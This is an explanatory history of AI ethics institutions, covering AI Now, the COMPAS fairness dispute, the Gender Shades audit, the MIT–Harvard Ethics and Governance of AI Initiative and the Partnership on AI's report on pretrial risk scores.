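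The AI Now Institute opened on 15 November 2017 with support from six NYU schools, including engineering, law and business. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a partner, and the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organisation, sat on the advisory board. The Leverhulme centre in Cambridge had opened a year earlier and covered some of the same ground, so the claim in NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* that the institute was the first of its kind is doubtful. Computer scientists had also held a yearly workshop on fairness since 2014, so Gershgorn (2017) exaggerated in *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger than code* when he wrote that there was almost no research on how AI affects society. AI Now was more unusual in giving civil-rights lawyers a role in directing the research.

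The AI Now Institute had an older ally in New York, Data & Society, which the Microsoft researcher danah boyd opened in 2014. Data & Society employed social scientists to study how data systems changed workplaces, schools and courts. Crawford and boyd had also worked together on a council on the ethics of "big data", which the National Science Foundation funded.

### Two kinds of fairness

The COMPAS dispute gave the field its best-known evidence and mathematical problem. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) explains how ProPublica obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them with criminal records by name and date of birth. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk". Its main comparison covered 7,214 people of all races.

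| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among all in the group | 51% | 39% |

Black defendants were more often wrongly scored as high risk, and white defendants were more often wrongly scored as low risk. After allowing for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending, ProPublica still found that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to receive a higher score.

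Northpointe, the vendor, replied in July 2016 that ProPublica had chosen the wrong comparison. Because a judge sees a score without knowing who will reoffend, the company compared how often people with the same label went on to reoffend. The rates were similar for both races, as the third row of the table shows. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the customers, mainly judges, and that the scores looked very different to a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal.

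Each side had a reasonable idea of fairness, but a small example shows why a score usually cannot satisfy both. In group A, 50 of 100 people will reoffend, and in group B, 20 of 100 will. A score correctly flags 80 percent of the future reoffenders in each group and wrongly flags 20 percent of the others, so both groups have the same error rates.

In group A, the score flags 40 people who reoffend and 10 who don't, so a flagged person has an 80 percent chance of reoffending. In group B, it flags 16 who reoffend and 16 who don't, so the chance is 50 percent. A judge who treats the flag as equally predictive in both groups will be too harsh on flagged people in group B.

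Suppose the designers now adjust the score so that 80 percent of the people it flags in each group reoffend, and it still catches 16 reoffenders in group B. It then wrongly flags 4 of the other 80 people in that group, or 5 percent. A person in group A who would not have reoffended is now four times as likely to be flagged as someone in group B who would not have.

The general relation is

f = c × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v,

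where f is the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged, c the share of reoffenders correctly flagged, p the share of the group who reoffend, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend. If c and v are the same for two groups but p differs, f must differ too, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2016, and Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved a similar result the same year.

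The mathematics explains how Northpointe could be right about its measure while ProPublica was right about the errors, but it does not determine which measure a court should prefer.

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that the two-year file included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. The last two rows of the table are therefore unreliable. The false-alarm rates hardly changed, because they are calculated only among people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's central finding stands.

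A more serious difficulty is that the data record arrests, not crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between the groups comes from policing, and neither measure of fairness can detect it.

### What a formula leaves out

AI Now took such difficulties as a reason to look beyond the software. In *AI Now Report 2018*, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) reviewed the main technical definitions of fairness and found problems with each. The simplest definition leaves race and sex out of the data, but this can produce unfair results. In ProPublica's data, 47.5 percent of women rated high risk reoffended, compared with 61.2 percent of men, so the same label overstated the danger from women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

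Whittaker and colleagues accepted that fairness measures could inform a discussion about what a system should achieve, but they worried that officials looking for a quick fix would treat any system that passed a test as free of bias. They also noted that researchers on educational testing had tried to define fairness mathematically between 1964 and 1973, and had stalled when they could not agree.

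In one of their examples, Boston's school district used an algorithm to set new starting times. The new times were meant to let older pupils sleep later, reduce the cost of buses and spread inconvenient hours more equally between races. The plan provoked such opposition that the city never introduced it, and the superintendent resigned. Civil-rights groups pointed out that many poorer parents could not change their working hours or pay for extra childcare.

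The designers had left out something that mattered to families, and better data would not have solved that. Whittaker and colleagues concluded that a city should consult the people affected before it sets the goals. That is sensible, but public meetings have their own bias, because the people with time to attend are often those the existing arrangements suit.

They also give the starker example of the American immigration authorities, who altered their risk-assessment program to recommend detention for every immigrant in custody. A program that flags everybody has the same error rates for every group, so it would pass the test that COMPAS failed.

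AI Now sought remedies mainly through law and changes in the balance of power. It wanted the agencies that already oversaw fields such as health, education and transport to regulate AI within them, and doubted that a single national AI safety body could know enough about every field. It asked vendors to give up trade secrecy when they sold to governments, so that outsiders could examine their systems. It wanted more money for lawsuits, unions and community groups, and published a study of court cases over government algorithms. It also worked with another group to map the labour, data and raw materials behind an Amazon Echo speaker.

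### *Gender Shades*

Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab when she found that face-detection software could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. In 2016 she founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which combined research with art and campaigning. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial programs that classify faces in photographs as male or female.

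Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly light-skinned people, so a program could score well on them and still fail on people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They rated each face's skin type on a six-point scale from dermatology and grouped the faces into lighter and darker. They then tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its program as Face++.

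Across all the photographs, the programs were right 88 to 94 percent of the time. The failures appeared only when the researchers looked at skin type and sex together. The last column below comes from *Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up that Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published in January 2019.

| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Darker women, retest of August 2018 |
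|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | – | – | – | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | – | – | – | – | 22.5% |

Two of the programs had error rates for darker-skinned women that were closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to zero. Official portraits are also easy to classify because the subject is usually well lit and facing the camera.

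The three companies named in 2018 had improved by the retest, while Amazon and Kairos, which Raji and Buolamwini tested for the first time, did about as badly as the others once had. This is decent evidence that public criticism speeds up repairs, but it is not conclusive, because there were only two companies for comparison. Amazon objected that guessing a person's sex is a different task from matching a face to a police database, and that the researchers had tested an outdated version. The first objection is fair, and *Gender Shades* does not estimate how often police software picks out the wrong person. But buyers had no public evidence that the police products were any better.

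The improvement posed a problem for the field, because more accurate systems are also more useful for surveillance, and people who object to surveillance itself have little reason to welcome lower error rates. In 2019 San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition. Microsoft, meanwhile, lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias, according to *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), an essay in The Intercept by Rodrigo Ochigame, a former Media Lab researcher. AI Now called for strict regulation and for communities to have the right to reject the technology.

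### From a workshop to a conference

*Gender Shades* appeared in the proceedings of FAT*, a new conference that brought much of the field together. In 2014 Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt had organised a one-day workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning at a large AI conference in Montreal. The first stand-alone conference on the subject, held at NYU in February 2018, drew several hundred computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists. The second, in Atlanta in January 2019, was run by the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, and had about 40 papers, more than twice as many as the first.

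Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative sponsored the conference. Ochigame saw this as part of a wider pattern of companies supporting research that suited them. In his view, companies want to avoid a ban and prefer voluntary principles or laws that require technical adjustments. Research on measuring and reducing bias helps them make that case, even if the researchers do not intend this.

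Ochigame's best example is Cynthia Dwork, lead author of a 2012 paper from Microsoft that did much to start the study of algorithmic fairness. She told him that discriminatory advertising had long troubled her, and that her managers had encouraged the work because Microsoft was building an advertising system and wanted to offer a service "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame believed Dwork's own motives were honest. Dwork later joined AI Now's advisory board.

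The example shows that a company had a commercial interest in fairness research, but not that it dictated the results. The sponsors did not keep out *Gender Shades*, which embarrassed Microsoft and had a Microsoft employee as co-author. It is harder to know which studies researchers never proposed because no company would fund them.

### Impact assessments and New York's task force

In April 2018 AI Now proposed algorithmic impact assessments for public agencies that want to use automated decision systems. It took the idea from environmental law, which requires developers to study a project's likely effects before building it. An agency would first publish a list of the systems it uses or plans to buy, and assess how each might harm people. Outside researchers would get access to the systems, and the public could comment. People who thought an assessment inadequate could challenge it.

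The procedure would uncover some problems before a system was in use, when an agency could still easily change its plans. It would also give journalists and lawyers information they could use, since people cannot contest a system they have never heard of. But environmental assessments have a reputation for becoming a formality, and an agency that assesses its own system has an interest in finding no harm. AI Now relied on outside access and the right of challenge to prevent both problems.

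In 2017 James Vacca, a New York City Council member, introduced a bill that would have required city agencies to publish the source code of their automated systems and let people try them with their own data. City officials and technology companies resisted, and the council settled for a task force to study the subject and make recommendations. The mayor appointed its members, including Whittaker, in May 2018.

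The task force never obtained a list of the systems the city was using. It had no legal power to demand one, and agencies could refuse to disclose information they considered sensitive. In April 2019 Barocas and another member, Julia Stoyanovich, told the council that the city had not given the task force information about a single system. Task force members also argued at length about what counted as an automated decision system, since a broad definition could include an ordinary spreadsheet and a narrow one could exclude the software that mattered most.

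The task force's official report, published in November 2019, gave general advice and proposed a central office to oversee such systems. In December AI Now published a rival "shadow report", edited by its policy director Rashida Richardson, which described the task force's failure and made more detailed proposals. The task force had stalled at the point where agencies would disclose which systems they used, which would have been the first step of an impact assessment.

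### Protest at Google

Whittaker had more success as an employee. In March 2018 journalists revealed that Google was helping the American military analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. Whittaker wrote a petition against the contract, and more than 3,000 colleagues signed it. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published a set of AI principles, which Public Seminar (2024) describes as the start of a trend among technology companies.

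Unlike most signers of the 2015 weapons letter, Google's engineers had bargaining power, because they could refuse to do the work and other companies were eager to hire them. Belfield gives this power much of the credit. That power depends on a shortage of skilled staff, and other contractors could still do the work Google declined.

On 1 November 2018 more than 20,000 Google workers around the world walked out. The immediate cause was a report that the company had paid $90 million to Andy Rubin, a senior executive, when he left after an accusation of sexual misconduct, which he denied. Whittaker was one of the organisers. The workers' demands included an employee representative on the board, and *AI Now Report 2018* recommended the same for AI companies a month later. Google did not agree to that demand, but it stopped forcing employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration.

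In April 2019 Whittaker said that Google had told her to give up her work on AI ethics and at AI Now if she wanted to stay. She called this retaliation, which the company denied. She left in July.

### Corporate money and independence

Until then, one of AI Now's founders had worked for Google and the other for Microsoft, and the institute had also accepted corporate money. The Intercept names Microsoft, Google and DeepMind as early funders. *AI Now Institute*, a profile on the conservative website InfluenceWatch, draws on the institute's own list of past donors and includes Microsoft Research and DeepMind, which Google owned, but not Google itself.

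Foundations also funded AI Now's work. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Crawford, Whittaker and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges support from the MacArthur Foundation. Luminate's *The AI Now Institute* lists a grant of $1.5 million over 44 months from 2017. Luminate is a philanthropic organisation founded by Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay and a funder of The Intercept. The grant averaged about $409,000 a year, a little over a third of Open Philanthropy's average annual support for Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley.

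Ochigame objected that technology companies bought respectability from such institutes and steered them away from legal restrictions. The second part of that charge fits AI Now poorly, because while it had corporate donors it called for strict regulation of facial recognition, criticised Google, Microsoft and Amazon by name, and argued that ethical codes were of little use without enforcement. The donors may still have gained some respectability by association. Outsiders also could not check how the money affected the choice of subjects.

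By mid-2022 the institute had become independent and refused donations from companies, including those it examined. It now has its own charitable status and says that foundations fund its general aims rather than particular projects. Ford Foundation's *AI Now Institute Inc* describes one such grant, of $1,015,000 for the year to August 2026. Foundations have preferences too, and AI Now's funders presumably chose it because they shared its suspicion of large technology companies.

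Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West now run the institute. They and Whittaker advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI from 2021. Whittaker became president of the Signal Foundation, which runs an encrypted messaging service, and remains AI Now's chief adviser. The institute has moved further from technical questions about bias. Its *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025) argues that the industry's vision for AI harms the public "whether or not the technology even works well". The institute's recent work covers data centres, health care, workplaces and national security. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, wants developers to adopt the established methods of safety engineering and rejects claims about human extinction as unsubstantiated.

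In June 2026 Myers West testified before the Senate Banking Committee, and a colleague spoke to a House subcommittee on the protection of workers, according to the AI Now Institute. In October another colleague, Aashna Agarwal, testified before the New York City Council, which had amended Vacca's disclosure bill to create a task force nearly nine years earlier.

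## The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative at MIT and Harvard

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative was a pooled fund that spent about $23 million on research, journalism and campaigning between 2017 and 2022. AI Now received $662,000 of this, and the FAT* conference received $166,714. Most of the money went to two university centres, which also helped choose the other recipients. In 2019 a former researcher at one of these centres argued that the whole discussion of "ethical AI" served technology companies that wanted to avoid binding law.

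### Five donors and two hosts

The donors announced the fund on 10 January 2017. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) gives its size as $27 million. Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated the Initiative in 2022 for the consultancy Caribou Digital, put the total at $26 million. They list $10 million each from Luminate and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, $5 million from the Knight Foundation and $1 million from the Hewlett Foundation. The announcement also included $1 million from the investor Jim Pallotta, which accounts for the difference.

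The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard studies the internet and society, and has many lawyers on its staff. The Media Lab at MIT builds experimental technology. Joichi Ito was its director, and Joy Buolamwini was a student there. In their joint proposal, the two centres identified two problems: engineers who understood AI had too little contact with scholars who understood its social and legal effects, and the people AI would affect knew very little about it.

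The fund made its first grants in July 2017, when it committed $7.6 million to nine organisations. The MIT Media Lab reported that $5.9 million of this was for the two hosts. Early work covered the quality of news and information, criminal justice, and driverless cars. A steering committee of 18 people, six of whom could vote, began work only in October, after the fund had committed about a third of what it would eventually spend. The committee hired Tim Hwang, who had led Google's public policy on AI, as director.

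The Initiative was meant to have a "Silicon Valley mindset", making decisions quickly and without much formal procedure. Hwang and the hosts found most of the other projects among people they already knew. The fund held one open competition, on AI and the news, in 2019.

### Where the money went

| Route | Awards | Total | Share | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the two hosts | 5 | $14,482,436 | 62.1% | $2.9 million |
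| Grants through the director's and hosts' networks | 29 | $8,093,448 | 34.7% | $279,000 |
| Open competition | 7 | $750,000 | 3.2% | $107,000 |

Spending was more concentrated than the hosts' share indicates. Harvard received another $1.3 million through five smaller grants, which brought the two universities' share to 68 percent. Some of the remaining money went to the hosts' offshoots. The Data Nutrition Project, which received $230,000 to develop labels for datasets, had begun in a programme that the hosts ran together. Berkman Klein had incubated the Digital Asia Hub in Hong Kong, which received $100,000. Etulain and colleagues also list Hwang himself as a recipient, for a 2021 online conference on media manipulation.

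The donors had intended much of this, since they named the hosts on the first day and wanted a research programme as well as a fund. But outsiders could compete for only 3 percent of the money. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, had invited applications for its 2015 grants and received nearly 300.

The informal method did let the fund back some good projects early. The Markup, a news site that investigates how powerful institutions use technology, received $750,000 before it had published anything. The seven winners of the open competition received the same amount in total. The Markup had raised $25 million by the end of the grant. Gordon Pennycook's group at the University of Regina received $275,000 to study misinformation, and he says other researchers have cited the resulting papers well over 2,000 times.

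However, people who fund their acquaintances tend to miss those outside their circle. Universities received 80 percent of the money. The evaluators counted six grantees outside the United States, but they overlooked the University of Regina in Canada, which makes seven. Two of the seven winners of the open competition were foreign, Chequeado in Argentina and Tattle in India, compared with five of the other 32 grantees. The numbers are small, but they suggest that open calls reach further.

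### The 2022 evaluation

The Miami Foundation, which managed the Initiative's money, hired Caribou Digital in August 2021 to evaluate the Initiative. Nobody had written down at the start how the grants were supposed to bring about change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct this afterwards. They read more than 200 documents, including the grantees' proposals and reports, and interviewed 30 people: 25 grantees, three people from the host centres and only two outsiders. Eight of the 37 grantees who received a survey answered it.

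The evaluators found over 250 publications. In a random sample of 45 academic publications, about a third had at least 100 citations and nearly a third had five or fewer. Of the 39 grantees, 14 gave examples of informing officials or companies, and 10 linked their work to a specific change in policy or practice. Seven reported no effect beyond their papers or prototypes.

The 26 percent figure rests largely on grantees' own reports, and the evidence for individual claims varied widely. The Mozilla Foundation said its fellows had contributed to Twitter's ban on political advertising and Pinterest's removal of anti-vaccination links, but conceded that such decisions were hard to attribute directly. The Oxford Internet Institute had much stronger evidence, because Amazon published an article crediting a paper by three of the institute's researchers for a bias test it had added to its cloud software.

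Some influence may also have gone uncounted, because companies rarely tell researchers which advice they have taken and some grantees had signed confidentiality agreements. Meedan, which develops fact-checking tools, told the evaluators that companies had changed policies because of its work, but that it could not report all of these changes. Even a complete count would not show how many of the changes would have happened without the grants.

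The Initiative had less success in forming a community. Its grantees met at one another's events, but it made no official effort to bring their projects together. The collaboration between the two hosts did not last. Some interviewees thought a community existed and that the hosts had helped build it. Others thought the field was healthy but that computer scientists and social scientists had still not come together.

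### Ito's resignation and Ochigame's charge

On 15 August 2019 Ito apologised for accepting money from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier whom prosecutors had charged with trafficking underage girls for sex. Epstein had given money to the Media Lab and to Ito's private venture funds. The apology did not mention that Epstein had already pleaded guilty to a child-prostitution charge in Florida when Ito took the money. *The New Yorker* then revealed that Ito had taken many steps to keep Epstein's name out of official records. In September Ito resigned from MIT and gave up a visiting post at Harvard and his seats on several boards, including that of the Knight Foundation, one of the Initiative's donors.

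Epstein was not among the Initiative's announced donors, and the scandal is not evidence against its research. It shows how much the Initiative depended on Joichi Ito, who ran one of the host centres, sat on the board of a donor and raised money from other wealthy donors.

Rodrigo Ochigame had worked in Ito's AI ethics group for 14 months and left on the day of the apology. In December he published his account in The Intercept, arguing that talk of "ethical AI" helps companies escape restrictions and bans by making voluntary principles and cheap technical changes look sufficient. Large companies may even prefer a mild law to none, because they can afford compliance specialists and smaller rivals may not be able to.

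Ochigame's best evidence is what insiders said in private. In December 2018, after a dispute over the Partnership on AI's draft statement on a California bail law, he and three colleagues urged Ito to take the Media Lab out of the Partnership, a membership body founded by large technology companies. One colleague wrote that neither MIT nor any non-profit had any power in it. Ito agreed with much of the criticism, but the lab stayed in. He told David Siegel, a hedge-fund billionaire he described as a "potential funder", that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say" against unreliable risk scores.

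Ochigame also attended a January 2019 meeting between Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the Partnership's founding co-chair. By Ochigame's account, the two men discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though they said they had started with better intentions. Neither responded to requests for comment. Ito told Ochigame that he had informally advised Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, on which AI ethicists Schmidt's foundation should fund.

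Ochigame's testimony is first-hand, but he had turned against the project, and readers have to rely on his selection of the emails. It is still persuasive, because Ito was criticising an arrangement that benefited his own lab. Most of it concerns the Partnership, so it is weaker evidence about the Initiative's grants. Ochigame wrote that most well-funded work on ethical AI suited the companies' agenda, but he gave no count. His claim that a corporate lobby "conjured" the field goes too far, since Barocas and Hardt held their first workshop in 2014 and ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS owed nothing to such a lobby.

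### Work the companies would not have wanted

The Initiative's money came mainly from people with a stake in the industry. Hoffman and Pierre Omidyar's Luminate supplied about 77 percent of the $26 million, and Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board while it lobbied for a mild facial recognition law. If the fund was part of an effort to prevent bans, it would probably have avoided groups that campaigned for them.

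The initiative gave $500,000 to the ACLU of Massachusetts, which used the money to hire a lawyer and expand its campaign against government use of facial recognition. The ACLU told the evaluators that it had won seven local bans, while Etulain and colleagues credit it with contributing to eight. Ochigame praised one Massachusetts city, Somerville, for passing a strict ban.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, received $235,000 and used part of it to submit legal arguments in cases about secret software. In one case, prosecutors relied on a DNA-analysis program. The court ordered the vendor to show its code to the defence, ruling that the vendor's interest in secrecy could not outweigh the defendant's rights. The group also belonged to a coalition that won a New York City law in 2020 requiring the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology they use.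 The law secured more disclosure than the city's task force on automated decisions had obtained.

The host centres also did work that is hard to reconcile with the charge. They helped to write a letter asking Massachusetts legislators to examine pretrial risk scores more thoroughly, and the legislators changed their bill accordingly. In July 2019 the Media Lab published a statement by researchers who had "grave concerns" about the technical flaws of such scores. Its website also carried *Beware corporate 'machinewashing' of AI*, by Obradovich, Powers and colleagues, which attacked corporate publicity about ethics and compared Google's and Microsoft's principles to oil companies' efforts to look green. One of those colleagues, Iyad Rahwan, had worked on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare, which the Initiative helped to fund.

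These grants refute the strongest version of the charge, that the money bought only harmless research, but a weaker version survives. The four advocacy groups that the Initiative supported received 5 percent of its money between them, and several of their victories came after Ochigame's essay, so he could not have taken them into account. One of his colleagues had also argued that the ACLU's membership lent respectability to the Partnership on AI. Funding a few fierce critics could likewise make a donor look more open-minded. But if support for critics counts as evidence of capture, it is hard to see how a donor could disprove it.

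Omidyar's money supported both the Initiative and The Intercept, which published the attack on it. Ochigame declined payment for the essay.

### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

By late 2019 so many people were accusing companies of ethics washing that some had begun to treat "ethics" itself as a corporate trick. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti objected to this in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). Bietti agreed that companies were using the word to defend self-regulation, but argued that many critics had accepted the companies' narrow idea of ethics. These critics spoke as if ethics consisted of advisory boards and lists of principles, when moral philosophy is a way of asking what people ought to do and why.

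She thought it was also a mistake to present ethics as an alternative to political organising. A campaigner who wants to ban facial recognition has to make a moral argument that using it would be wrong even if it made no errors. Otherwise, the campaigner can object only to the error rates, which the vendor can promise to reduce. Bietti's point is sound, but it does not help an official tell whether a particular ethics board is sincere. The official would need to know who appoints its members and whether the company has ever followed advice that cost it money.

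Bietti's draft is dated 1 December 2019, nearly three weeks before Ochigame's essay, so she was not responding to that essay. He is also a poor example of the attitude she had in mind. He thought some of the research was useful, especially in the humanities and social sciences, and his demand for legal limits on surveillance and automated violence was itself moral. He complained that without such limits, discussion of ethics would always come second to profit.

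The argument has continued. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warns that people can use criticism of AI to avoid responsibility for the values and behaviour that AI systems pick up from them. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022), in *Economies of Virtue*, focused more on money. They reprinted Ochigame's essay and argued that cuts in public funding had pushed universities towards the companies their researchers were supposed to scrutinise. They included themselves in this criticism, admitting that AI ethics was unusually easy to get funded and that their own book had begun with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars.

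## The Partnership on AI and the companies' own ethics bodies

The Partnership on AI, which Ochigame and his colleagues urged the Media Lab to leave, is a charity in San Francisco whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups. Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary DeepMind announced it on 28 September 2016. Its staff and members study the effects of AI and recommend good practice, but members do not have to follow the recommendations.

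### Seats, members and money

The companies sent researchers to the launch. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had earlier organised a scientific society's panel on the long-term future of AI, and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind became interim co-chairs. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), Suleyman wrote that AI needed "new models of open collaboration and accountability". According to TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the founders promised to fund the organisation, publish its research under an open licence and share the board equally with outsiders, and said the organisation did not intend to lobby governments. Horvitz said in Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016) that its research might still help regulators see where rules were appropriate.

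The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* set out eight principles that the founders agreed on. Members commit to benefit as many people as possible, listen to the public, support open research on the effects of AI, and oppose uses of AI that would violate human rights. A company and a campaign group could both accept the commitment on human rights and still disagree about whether police use of facial recognition violates anyone's rights.

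Fortune (2016) reported that each of the five founders would have a seat on a board of ten. Apple joined in January 2017, and the board grew to twelve, with six directors from outside the companies. According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, and Google and DeepMind share a seat. The directors approve the overall strategy and decide who may join, but they have no say over the findings of individual projects. This should prevent a company from using its director to suppress a report, though it also means that the outside directors cannot toughen one.

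Company directors may have gained a majority on the board in 2018, the year of the dispute over California's bail law. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* list six company directors and six others for 2017, including Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Carol Rose of the ACLU. For 2018 they list six company directors and three others, though that list may be incomplete. The treasurer and secretary worked for DeepMind and Microsoft.

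In May 2017 the Partnership on AI announced 22 new members, eight of them companies. The non-profits included the Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Leverhulme centre, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, so the Partnership had members from both AI safety and AI ethics. Data & Society (2017), which joined at the same time, wrote that the themes of the planned work included safety-critical AI, fairness and transparency, jobs, and collaboration between people and AI systems. In October 2018 Baidu became the first Chinese company to join. By April 2019 the Partnership had more than 80 members, over half of them non-profits.

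| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $7.5 million | $0.8 million | $6.6 million |
| 2018 | $10.2 million | $3.0 million | $13.9 million |
| 2019 | $6.1 million | $7.2 million | $12.8 million |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | $8.5 million | $12.0 million |
| 2024 | $9.0 million | $8.4 million | $7.2 million |

Almost all of the Partnership's income up to 2019 came from contributions. In its first three years it received $23.8 million and spent $11.1 million, leaving net assets equal to about 21 months of spending at the 2019 rate. It could therefore have kept operating for a while if a founder had stopped contributing.

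The Partnership on AI's filings do not separate company money from foundation money. The founding companies made multi-year grants, and every company that joins contributes yearly. The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as general support. Its 2025 annual report put its income at 53 percent corporate and 47 percent philanthropic. The corporate share was probably higher at the start, when the organisation relied on the founders' grants, but there is no comparable figure for 2019.

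### The California bail law

In August 2018 California passed Senate Bill 10, which would have replaced cash bail with risk scores. As EFF explained, every county would have to rate the people it arrested as being at low, medium or high risk of missing court or committing a crime that endangered the public. The Judicial Council of California (2018), which makes rules for the state's courts, proposed two rules on how judges should use the scores and invited comments until 14 December.

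That November the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the council. The staff wrote that they saw "room to impact this legislation", according to The Intercept. Seven months earlier Terah Lyons, the executive director, had told Congress that the Partnership was a resource for policymakers. Ochigame considered this an attempt to influence legislation by an organisation that claimed not to lobby, though he conceded that it might not meet the legal definition of lobbying. American law generally treats commenting on draft rules differently from lobbying legislators, so the Partnership may technically have kept its promise.

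The Media Lab researchers objected mainly that the draft set out minimum requirements for using risk scores responsibly in bail decisions. They opposed this use of the scores and did not believe technical adjustments could make the scores fair. One of Ochigame's colleagues wrote that the draft would "validate" the scores by treating bias as a technical problem that better data could solve.

A coalition of campaign groups, including Black Lives Matter, described how the harm could compound. If police patrol a neighbourhood heavily, they arrest more of its residents. Those arrests raise the residents' scores, so courts detain more of them before trial, and detention makes conviction more likely. The convictions then raise their scores further. This cycle would continue even if the arrest records were accurate.

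Several members of the Partnership also commented under their own names. Human Rights Watch (2018) had opposed SB 10 because it relied on risk scores and gave judges too much discretion. The group now argued that the proposed rules offered no meaningful protection against misuse. EFF asked for real restrictions on the scores. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a policy group in Washington, filed a joint comment with AI Now and several civil-rights groups. In *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, Koepke argued that the rules needed significant changes to be constitutionally defensible.

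### Ten requirements

By the following spring the project covered risk scores throughout the United States. On 26 April 2019 the Partnership published its first research report, *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. The Partnership's staff wrote it with suggestions or drafting from 30 to 40 member organisations, and the working group on fairness, transparency and accountability contributed most. The report set ten minimum requirements for using the scores.

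The first three concern the predictions. Like ProPublica's figures, the tools rely on records of arrests, not crimes. Black Americans are much more likely than white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, though the two groups use it at similar rates. Developers would have to correct for these differences using other evidence, such as surveys of crime victims, and show that the correction had worked. The Partnership knew of no tool that did this.

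Leaving race out of the data does not solve the problem either. The report gives the example of an insurer that charges more for driving at night. Some night drivers are coming home from parties, perhaps drunk, while others work night shifts. If the insurer has no data on parties, it will charge the shift workers for the party-goers' accidents. Similarly, asking defendants how many of their friends have been arrested can bring race back into a score. Many tools also combine the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest into one score. Someone who missed court because there was no bus may only need transport, but that score cannot show this.

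The next three requirements deal with how people use the scores. A judge who sees the highest level on a five-point scale might assume it means at least an 80 percent risk. In a study of one such tool, only 35 percent of defendants at that level missed court or had a new arrest before trial. The Partnership also wanted each prediction to show its margin of error, because a 60 percent risk means much less if the true figure could be from 30 to 90 percent. Judges and court staff would need training in reading the results.

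The remaining four requirements are about public control. Policymakers, not vendors, should choose the cut-off for "high risk", since it determines how many people courts detain. Governments should refuse to use tools whose vendors claim trade secrecy, and defendants should receive enough information to challenge their scores. Courts should also commission independent reviews and publish them. The Partnership listed algorithmic impact assessments, which AI Now had proposed a year earlier, as one form of review.

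Nearly all the contributors agreed that existing tools were not ready to help decide whom to detain without an individual hearing, but disagreed about whether any future tool could be. Some doubted that anyone could collect good enough data. Another objection was that using a score means judging a person partly by what other people with similar records have done. According to VentureBeat, other members thought a tool might do better than a biased judge.

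Participants in the Partnership's discussions widely thought the tools should be compared with other reforms that might achieve the same aims, not only with existing judges. For example, a score might be fairer than cash bail but help less than driving defendants to court. This comparison makes it much harder to justify buying a tool merely because the present system is bad.

The Partnership said policymakers should either stop using the tools in decisions to detain people or meet the ten requirements first. It said it did not believe any existing tool would satisfy all ten. It accepted that scores might reasonably be used to release more people automatically, but opposed detaining anyone automatically without a prompt individual hearing.

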